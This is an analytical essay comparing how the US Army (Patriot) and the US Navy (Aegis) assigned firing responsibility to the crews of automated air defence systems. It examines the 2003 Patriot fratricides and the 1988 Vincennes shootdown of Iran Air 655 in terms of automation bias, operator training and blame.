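# Who answers for an automated weapon: rules of responsibility for human operators

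## Two rules for the person at the console

Some air defence systems can detect an approaching aircraft or missile, work out what it probably is and fire at it without human help. Armed forces still put people at the consoles and have to tell them what their job is. When the computer labels an object hostile, the operator may have only seconds to act, usually cannot see the object and may have no time to ask anyone about it. What the operator does next depends partly on the evidence on the screen and partly on what the service has already taught its crews about whose judgement counts.

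Under the trust-the-system rule, a service teaches crews that the machine's judgement is normally better than theirs and that they should follow it. Under the operator-answers rule, it teaches them that the crew, and above all its commander, answers for every decision to fire, whatever the machine advised. A service can convey either rule without anyone saying it aloud, through its written doctrine, the mode in which it tells crews to run the system, the number and seniority of the people it assigns, how it trains them, and how it treats them after an error.

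The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, and the US Navy's Aegis, which defends ships, offer the closest comparison of the two rules. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, traces both systems to the late 1960s. The Department of Defense considered merging the two development programmes at the time but concluded that full commonality was impractical. The services developed very similar systems separately and came to operate them very differently.

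### From radar return to missile launch

Both systems start with a radar that detects an object and follows it as a "track". The computer classifies the track, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and then either the computer or the crew identifies it as friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence is mostly indirect: position, speed, altitude, course, electronic emissions, and the response to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A correct reply suggests that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply could mean either an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

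The next stage is the engagement, which covers the decision to fire and the firing itself. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist whose involvement with Patriot goes back to the late 1970s, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. Montgomery calls the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and the second "human-on-the-loop". An operator who freezes therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

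*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the functions of the two systems. A condensed version of the comparison follows.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by hand | A person weighs location, speed, IFF reply and emissions, then labels the track | The same |
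| Automatic identification | Three separate functions, which the crew can activate singly or together: one sends IFF queries within a set area, one assigns identities, one clears false tracks such as weather from the display | One mode, which assigns identities |
| Semi-automatic engagement | The system picks out threatening tracks and notifies the crew, who fire | The system picks out and ranks threatening tracks, and the crew fire |
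| Automatic engagement | The system fires at tracks that meet set parameters; a person can halt it | The same |

The match is close, but the second row leaves out an important difference. Aegis crews write much of the system's logic themselves as "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a track's position, motion, identity, IFF reply and category. Montgomery explains that before a deployment the crew collects the characteristics of likely threats in the region and loads rules to suit, and that it should revise them when the ship moves to another area. Patriot crews could adjust far less in automatic mode, which Hawley calls mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator could influence the engagement logic. He reports that a contractor's engineer told him this logic came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s built to fight the opening salvo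 of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded air, where mistaken identifications are much more likely.

An Aegis crew helps set the rules whose results it will answer for, but it may not understand them. Montgomery found that Aegis operators distrusted the system partly because they did not know how the doctrine statements would interact once loaded.

### What goes wrong when people watch machines

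In supervisory control, a person watches an automated system and steps in when needed instead of operating it directly. After Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the general commanding the Army's air defence centre asked how to establish vigilance at the right time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who recounts the question, doubts that it has a good answer. He argues that people are poor at staying alert through long stretches when nothing happens, and poor at keeping track of the broader situation, which they need to do to know when to intervene. In his view, it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

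The best-known failure in this role is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a driver using autopilot misses an obstacle the car did not detect. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when an air defence operator approves a shot at a friendly aircraft because the screen shows an enemy missile.

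Requiring human approval protects less against the second kind than it appears to. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The safeguard worked as designed but didn't prevent the error. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* puts part of the blame on how engineers divide the work. They automate every function they can and leave the operator the rest, which is to monitor the engagement and override it when the logic is wrong.

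The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice because it comes from an automated system. Kahn and colleagues present the Navy's worst Aegis accident, the 1988 destruction of the airliner Iran Air 655 by the USS Vincennes, as a case of bias against the automation, since Aegis's information about the aircraft was correct and the crew reported it wrongly. The label fits only loosely, because by Kahn and colleagues' own account the crew, under extreme stress, did not seem to take in what the system showed, which is different from rejecting it.

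A service that wants to reduce one of these errors can easily produce more of the other. Crews may dismiss a correct warning if they constantly hear about the machine's faults, or approve a wrong one if they constantly hear about its successes. Commanders also can't judge how much crews will rely on the machine just by asking them. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* notes that people list many reasons for distrusting AI but rely heavily on automated products in practice.

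### How the Army and the Navy taught opposite lessons

Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation can instil automation bias in its crews, or the opposite bias, with much the same technology. They describe the Army's handling of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's handling of Aegis as biased towards the human.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley dates the change to the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the result. The crews had a sound reason to switch, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step of the engagement. By 2002 official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. By then the Army had also lowered the experience level of Patriot crews and cut their training. Critics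 complained that the remaining training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgement. The result was a force given to "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in words that Kahn and colleagues quote.

These choices reinforced one another. If the machine is nearly always right, experienced crews look like an unnecessary expense, and an inexperienced crew has few grounds to disagree with it.

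The Navy put a deliberate human step before the launch. Part of that step is a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the ship's vertical missile launchers when it is off. Aegis can run from detection to firing by itself, but Montgomery reports that Navy doctrine calls for a person to authorise the shot. She concludes from interviews with Aegis operators that they regard the decision to use lethal force as part of command. A commanding officer may delegate some tasks to a tactical action officer, but they understand that the decision to fire belongs to the captain. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, also work on identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even while the system runs automatically.

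The training evidence is more mixed than the contrast suggests. In a 1991 manual, the Navy told sailors that their IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, which discourages blind trust. But in the same passage it told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply arrived, so a crew could doubt its equipment and still be quick to shoot. Kahn and colleagues also cite the manual's closing call for "total commitment" as a sign that responsibility rests on the watch-standers. This is weak support, since almost any military manual might end that way. Montgomery's interviews are better evidence for the operator-answers rule.

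Her paper also makes the case against that rule. It opens with an invented scene in which a destroyer, the USS Nitze, sails past a disputed reef in the South China Sea with the inhibit key turned to off. Supersonic missiles appear, and by the time the crew sounds the alarm, the ship has less than five seconds left. The scene doesn't show how often this would happen, but faster missiles do leave less time for a captain who must approve each shot. Montgomery thinks the Navy's practice places an unreasonable expectation of near-omniscience on commanding officers.

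It is hard to say how much of the difference in behaviour comes from the rules, because the Army and the Navy also used their systems under different conditions. Patriot had a narrow task against a known type of threat, and junior soldiers with limited experience ran it. An Aegis ship has to watch in every direction for many types of threat, often in peacetime, when one mistaken launch could start a crisis. Each service may have chosen the rule that suited its mission, in which case the mission accounts for some of what the crews did. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both the Vincennes shootdown and the Patriot fratricides (the military term for firing on one's own or allied forces) to flawed acquisition and software development. That explanation is partly compatible with one based on the rules, since bad software can put the wrong label on a track or display the right one badly,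 and the rule then affects whether anyone questions what is on the screen.

The trust-the-system rule describes the Patriot force between the two Iraq wars much better than it describes later crews. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right and began teaching trainees how to query its identifications.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about these rules easily go wrong because "responsible" has several distinct meanings, which people tend to confuse after an accident. It can mean that a service has assigned an officer a duty in advance, such as deciding whether to fire. It can mean that the officer has causal control, which depends on having enough time, good enough information and a control that works. It can mean that the officer deserves blame for falling short of what one could fairly expect of a person with that training in that position. It can also mean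 that the institution punishes the officer afterwards, which it can do even if the officer doesn't deserve it.

One officer's case from 2003 shows that the four do not always go together. After the second Patriot shootdown, which killed a US Navy pilot, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director, who supervised the engagement from the battalion's command post. The board faulted him for not terminating the engagement after launch. The duty was plainly his. He had some control, because crews can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but he could use it only if he recognised within moments that something was wrong. Whether he was to blame is disputed. The board held that the evidence available at the time was sufficient, while Hawley saw hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them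 to do and what the command climate encouraged.

If Hawley is right, the Army's board judged the tactical director under the opposite rule from the one he was trained to follow. The Army had taught Patriot crews for years to rely on the system, and then it proposed to discipline him for failing to overrule it. The rule a service applies after an accident can therefore differ from its written rule, and crews may learn more from the one it applies.

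Operators can also be blamed before anyone has established how much control they had. *Machine Failing* recounts that when the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The operator-answers rule risks putting operators in that position because it settles only the first of the four meanings. A navy can make a captain answerable for every missile by writing an order, but giving the captain the time and information to decide well also takes design, staffing and training.

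## The US Army's Patriot in 2003, when crews were told to trust the system

Between 1984 and 2003 the Army reversed its rule on Patriot's automatic mode, and crews learned to fire quickly at whatever the system labelled a missile. In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft because the system had labelled them missiles.

### How trust became the rule

Patriot had an automatic mode partly because it came with the Safeguard logic, according to Hawley, who worked on the Army's development studies. He writes that the Army could also imagine Cold War emergencies in which a mostly automated defence would be useful. Some people in the Army wanted to use the mode routinely, but the early studies suggested not doing so against ordinary aircraft, because the engagement logic was "brittle", meaning that it could not deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous tracks.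 Crews would have to sort out the ambiguous cases themselves, if they had the time and expertise.

The 1991 Gulf War ended the Army's caution. The Army came home "very full of itself", in Hawley's phrase, though analysts later disputed how many Scuds its missiles had hit. Hawley also recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to classification errors in automatic mode, but none ended in a shootdown. In 1992 he wrote a working paper on what researchers already knew about people and automation. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be careful with automatic mode, without success. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

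The Army's own tests are better evidence than one man's warning. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, Hawley (2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes but did not fully solve the problem, and the crews' training and procedures never covered it. When evaluators saw operators make mistakes in tests, the usual response was to call these isolated training issues that could be fixed later, but most were never fixed. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so the Army was teaching them to rely on a function that its own tests had found unreliable.

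Staffing made errors less likely to be noticed, because the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the two places where a crew might have caught them: the engagement control station, the van from which a battery fires, and the battalion post that coordinates several batteries. It trained them for air battles much as it trained them to pack up and set up the equipment, by drilling routines. A crew that could perform the routines could join the duty roster. Hawley argues that operators trained this way become brittle in the same way as the software, because they too can handle only the cases that someone foresaw.

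The 2002 manual, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, stressed how little time the user has once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. That reasoning assumes the classification is correct, so a crew that accepts it will hurry whenever the screen shows a ballistic missile, even if the system has misclassified the target.

### The Tornado

Patriot units in the Iraq war had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, notes that they had no air defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A crew following its orders could therefore fire at an aircraft only if it mistook the aircraft for a missile.

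One Patriot crew trusted the system just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early on the 23rd in Kuwait. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. Its crew had checked that the IFF switches were set correctly, and the pilot had just begun his descent towards Ali Al Salem air base.

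A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same airspace. Its computer identified hostile missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and an IFF query got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly at about 18,000 feet.

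The IFF check failed in both modes. All coalition aircraft used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls working without a proper link to headquarters "autonomous" operation, a term unrelated to automatic mode.

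The board listed Patriot's firing doctrine and training among the causes. It found that crews tended to fire early and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognize false alarms. It also found that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

That finding is the strongest evidence that the trust-the-system rule contributed to the deaths, but it has limits. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The board also concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Even a sceptical crew might have fired, because it would have had a minute to decide, with a missile symbol closing on it, no IFF reply and no view of the wider air picture. But the rule left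 the crew with no practised way of using that minute. They had never learned what a false alarm looked like, and the Army had taught them that waiting was a mistake.

### The F/A-18

Hawley writes that commanders responded to the first shootdown by having batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could still track and classify objects, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch.

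On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting was preventing a launch. The first launcher to become available fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

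The missile was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and it locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had been on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News. Hawley doubts the crew knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft.

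Other accounts describe a different error. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official finding that two Patriot batteries mistook White's jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and Hawley's own 2007 review also says that the aircraft was misclassified. The difference matters because a careful operator checking a real but mislabelled aircraft might have seen signs of a friendly jet, such as an IFF reply or an aircraft's speed. With an empty track, the operator could have found at most that nothing was there.

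### Who or what fired

The sources also disagree about whether people fired these missiles or only failed to stop them. For the Tornado, Breaking Defense states that the Patriots were in automatic mode, and Hawley implies the same by saying that the standby measure allowed the system to "remain" in that mode. The RAF board's summary doesn't give the mode, but it describes a crew that decided to engage and launched. The board says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 review says less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different points, but neither explains its figure.

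The sources conflict more sharply over the F/A-18. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy. According to that report, the system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That sounds like semi-automatic mode, and it does not fit Hawley's account of an order that accidentally triggered an automatic launch.

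| Source | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Crew decided and launched; no mode stated | Outside its scope |
| Defense Science Board | "Largely automatic" protocol in the war as a whole; no mode stated | The same |
| Hawley | Automatic, by implication | Automatic, with launchers on standby until the order |
| Breaking Defense | Automatic | The same as Hawley |
| Brookings, citing the Center for Naval Analyses | No mode stated | Operator approved the system's recommendation |
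| Kahn and colleagues | Semi-automatic in "some of the incidents", without saying which | The same |

Hawley's account of the second shootdown is the most detailed, and he studied the incidents for the Army with access to the classified board reports. His account may be consistent with the naval analysts' if they counted the order to bring the launchers to ready as the approval, though this is a guess. The public evidence does not settle the question for the Tornado.

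In all of these accounts, people acted on a label that nobody had effectively checked, so the conclusion that they trusted the system too much hardly depends on the mode. The mode matters far more for blame, because an operator who approves a launch has at least decided to fire, while a director who triggers one by accident has decided to do something else.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, according to Hawley's 2007 review. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board counts three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, but in the third a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

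The Board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. They were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, which made them easier targets in some respects. Still, a rule that made crews hesitate over every missile track might also have led to deaths, which is a reason not to call the trust-the-system rule a plain mistake.

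The trouble was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Over 30 days there were nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, which the Board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, a rate that would look excellent in a test report. But those two shootdowns were 18 percent of the 11 engagements. When real targets are very rare, even a tiny error rate among friendly aircraft can make a large share of the alarms false.

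A crew's own experience would not have corrected its trust in Patriot. An operator could watch the system sort friendly traffic correctly for weeks and reasonably conclude that it was almost never wrong. But to judge a missile alarm, the operator needed to know how often such alarms were false, and most crews saw too few of them to find out. Only the Army could have told them, using results from its tests.

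The Board concluded that Patriot's automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It also found that the Mode 4 IFF system had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A missing IFF reply was therefore much weaker evidence of an enemy than it must have seemed to the crew that fired on the Tornado. The Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

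Much of what is publicly known about Patriot's training comes from Hawley, who had predicted trouble and had some interest in being proved right. The findings of the Board's task force therefore carry extra weight. The task force finished work in June 2004, before Hawley's team reported to the Army that October, and the RAF board had published its summary in May. Both the task force and the RAF board concluded that training had taught the crews to trust the system.

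### The reprimand

Official findings differed on the conduct of the people involved in the two shootdowns. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that those who fired on the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director was recommended for a reprimand. NBC News reports a finding that soldiers had violated standard procedures in the launch, but the published summary did not say which procedures or how.

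The public knows little about the board's reasoning. The full reports are classified, and Hawley is the source for the reprimand. He does not list the evidence the board considered sufficient or say whether the Army issued the reprimand. According to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review. A spokeswoman told the newspaper she did not know how the review had turned out.

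There is a fair case for the board. The director could be expected to know which mode his batteries were in. Patriot had shot down the Tornado only eleven days earlier, and commanders had introduced the standby setting because they no longer wanted the system to fire without a further check. By 2 April he had more reason than the first crew to question a missile track.

Hawley's charge of hindsight bias still has force. A track's oddities stand out once investigators know it was false, but the director saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile and had very little time to act. Hawley had also described this kind of failure eleven years before it happened, which makes it harder to blame on one officer's carelessness. The standby setting gave crews a pause before launch, but nobody had trained them in what to look for during that pause, and the system stayed in automatic mode.

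Much of Hawley's case comes from the Army's own investigators. They were among the critics of Patriot's rote drills, complained of "blind faith in technology", and concluded that the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Their findings don't rule out that this officer missed something obvious. To show that he did, the board would have had to compare him with a director who had the same training and saw the same screen. The published summary contains no such comparison.

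Hawley has the better argument on the public evidence, at least about the crew's trust in the system. The mode confusion is harder to excuse, since an officer who orders launchers to ready should know what the order will do. But that criticism concerns the order, and Hawley reports that the board faulted the director for what he failed to do after the launch.

Accident investigations often stop at the operator. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado, gives the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's explanation. Investigators trace a chain of events backwards, and it is hard to find a single event that made the operator decide as he did. Training and habit are not events, so investigators leave them out of the chain. Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before,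 but no one has reported a proposal to reprimand any of them. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the young men at the consoles responsible.

### What the Army and the Air Force changed

The quickest response was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. The Air Force already had operational control of Patriot units, but they could fire in self-defence without asking. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew that authority and let a battery fire only with specific permission from its controller. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Patriot launched no more missiles, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. He reports that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

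The Army then changed the controls. In Armed Forces Journal in 2011, Hawley describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby and requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. According to Brookings, a later Army manual is stricter about aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles. Crews may engage these only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose the mode and typically use automatic.

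The manual rule protects only aircraft that the system has classified as aircraft. In 2003, Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile before the F/A-18 was hit, so the rule would still have let both crews use automatic mode. Preventing a repeat depends on better classification or on someone questioning the label.

To help crews question the system, the Army tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, which Hawley compares to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If the center worked, it would take over the firing decision from the existing posts, because the Army had begun to accept that two people in a van could no longer manage that decision. In the 2006 test of this arrangement and its new software, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without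 reaching the required standard. Hawley summarizes the request to release the software to units as nonetheless reporting that all was well and mostly ignoring the human problems.

Training improved less than the equipment did. Instructors taught trainees to question identifications and added scenarios based on the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley's team also worked with the Air Defense School on a trial course for an operational unit, in which expert instructors led repeated practice on difficult cases. The results were good, and units gained access to the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most. Around 2011, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, still said that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

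The Army's personnel system made this worse by moving people on before they became proficient. Hawley estimates that operators need several years of full-time work to reach even a middle level of competence. In 2017 he found that crews still did not stay in hands-on jobs long enough. He also found that courses were not much longer, that most changes were additions to an old curriculum, and that errors like those of 2003 still appeared when tests departed from the script. The Army may have changed its training since then.

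Hawley wanted soldiers to decide case by case, from experience, when to trust the system, rather than distrust it across the board. He warned that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who hold the automation back too tightly. He objected to counting any human presence as control. US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience "a warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy officials. He concluded from more than 35 years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By that standard, crews still needed training to judge which shots to refuse, even after Weapon Safe restored their power to refuse them.

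## The US Navy's rule that the crew answers, and the USS Vincennes in 1988

When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had decided for themselves what the aircraft was. Their computer had not classified it for them, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 fired at targets that their computer had labelled as missiles. The captain of the Vincennes turned the firing key under a Navy rule that made him answerable for his ship.

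### What a captain answers for

US Navy Regulations set out that rule in Article 0802, part of a chapter titled *The Commanding Officer*. The federal version, *32 C.F.R. § 700.802 Responsibility*, opens the same way: "The responsibility of the commanding officer for his or her command is absolute". The only exceptions are where competent authority has relieved the captain or where other regulations provide otherwise. Captains may delegate the execution of details, but this "shall in no way relieve" them of their continued responsibility. *§ 700.801 Applicability* (2013) extends the provisions, where pertinent, to whoever is standing the command duty.

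The regulation also gives captains authority to match their responsibility, but the captain of the Vincennes had too little time and too little accurate information to use it well.

The regulation makes the captain responsible for "the safety, well-being, and efficiency of the entire command", which means the captain's own ship and crew, not the people in an aircraft the ship might fire at. Orders in the Persian Gulf in 1988 also emphasized protecting the captain's own ship. The fullest record is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which combines Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report with his superiors' comments. Fogarty wrote that a captain's primary responsibility under the rules of engagement was to defend the ship. After an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, commanders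 received revised rules stressing that they need not wait for someone to shoot at them.

A captain who answered for every engagement therefore also answered for failing to engage. Fogarty thought that Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes felt this, and that having two other ships under his tactical control that morning intensified his feeling of responsibility to defend them. The rule that the operator answers can make a captain quicker to fire at a possible threat, as well as slower to fire at a doubtful target.

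The 1991 manual that warned sailors about faulty IFF equipment and asked for their "total commitment" is poor evidence that the Vincennes crew had been trained in scepticism, because it came out three years after the shootdown. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as one in which people made a mistake despite such training, but one of the crew's mistakes was to believe an IFF reading.

### What the crew had set up beforehand

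Aegis lets a captain decide before a fight how much the system may do without the crew's approval. Its doctrine settings for firing are the semi-automatic Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the weapon that Aegis guides) and the automatic Auto-Special. A captain near a busy airport might let the computer send IFF queries but leave all firing to the crew. A captain who expected a salvo of missiles might turn on Auto-Special for fast, low tracks from one direction.

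A captain who turns on Auto-Special is deciding to fire at whatever meets the crew's preset conditions, perhaps hours before anything does. The Navy's regulation covers that decision as fully as a shot a sailor fires by hand, even though the captain makes it without seeing the target.

The settings the Vincennes was using are not public, because the released version of Fogarty's report omits his findings on them. The rest of the record leaves little doubt that people fired the missiles. The missile system supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned the key. Fogarty mentions only one weapon in an automatic mode, a close-range defensive gun, and its "hold fire" setting was on.

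Several people were involved between radar detection and firing. An identification supervisor identified each radar track. A tactical information coordinator passed reports over the internal voice circuit in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fought the ship. An anti-air warfare coordinator was supposed to oversee the ship's air defence. Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as his adviser.

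That last change weakened the checks. It left the anti-air warfare coordinator working largely as a console operator, and the officer in that post on 3 July had not finished qualifying for it. The adviser coordinated air defence for both the ship and the wider force, and also had to report by radio on the air and surface fights. Although the Vincennes had the staffing that supporters of the Navy's approach praise, most of its air reports reached the captain through the adviser, who was overloaded. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, later concluded that the arrangement had deprived Rogers of a double check.

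### The seven minutes of Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. One group fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. At about 10:13 Iranian time, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on boats closing on them.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used and where it had recently moved F-14 fighters. The Vincennes's radar detected the flight almost at once. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no match. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

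The airliner's transponder was correctly replying throughout with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. However, the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Only military aircraft use Mode II.

Fogarty traced the mistake to a separate IFF control box. An operator queried an aircraft by selecting its track and setting a "range gate", the distance from which the box would accept replies. The gate did not move with the track, and the supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the box probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis itself never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

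The supervisor's report spread through the room, and an operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen. The table compares the crew's actions and reports with data that analysts later recovered from the ship's tapes, according to the Department of Defense.

| Iranian time | What the crew did or reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An operator labels the track "unknown–assumed enemy" | Mode III reply, 47 nautical miles away |
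| 10:20 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 | Mode III reply only; 6,160 feet |
| 10:21 | The adviser tells the flagship that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft | 7,000 feet |
| 10:22 | Rogers holds fire as the aircraft reaches 20 miles | 10,000 feet |
| 10:23 | The tactical information coordinator begins reporting a falling altitude | 12,000 feet at 14 miles |
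| 10:24 | Rogers turns the key | 12,950 feet at missile launch; 13,500 feet when hit |

Rogers spent most of those minutes on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed at 10:20, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the room. When an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The flagship agreed to the engagement but told the Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. The flagship had no usable live data link to check the ship's reports.

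The warnings went out on military and civilian distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to commercial aircraft. Crews used to warning off Iranian military aircraft had almost no practice with an airliner that failed to answer.

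Rogers held fire at 20 miles against his adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to support the F-14 report. His restraint is the best evidence that answering for the shot made him careful. But the aircraft kept coming, nobody answered the warnings, and his crew now told him it was diving and speeding up. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, killing all 290 people on board.

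### Was Aegis right?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. They are right about the climb. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

According to the Navy's investigation, Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so claims that the crew rejected its judgement are wrong. Aegis recorded a Mode III code, which fitted an airliner but did not rule out a military aircraft. People entered the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

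The identification supervisor trusted his IFF box too readily, and the record does not show that the rest of the crew distrusted their equipment. They mostly relied on one another. Rogers's adviser testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable, and Rogers relied on the adviser because he thought his operators were better trained to read a console than he was. Spoken reports took the place of the data on the screens, and the adviser did not check the reports against the data.

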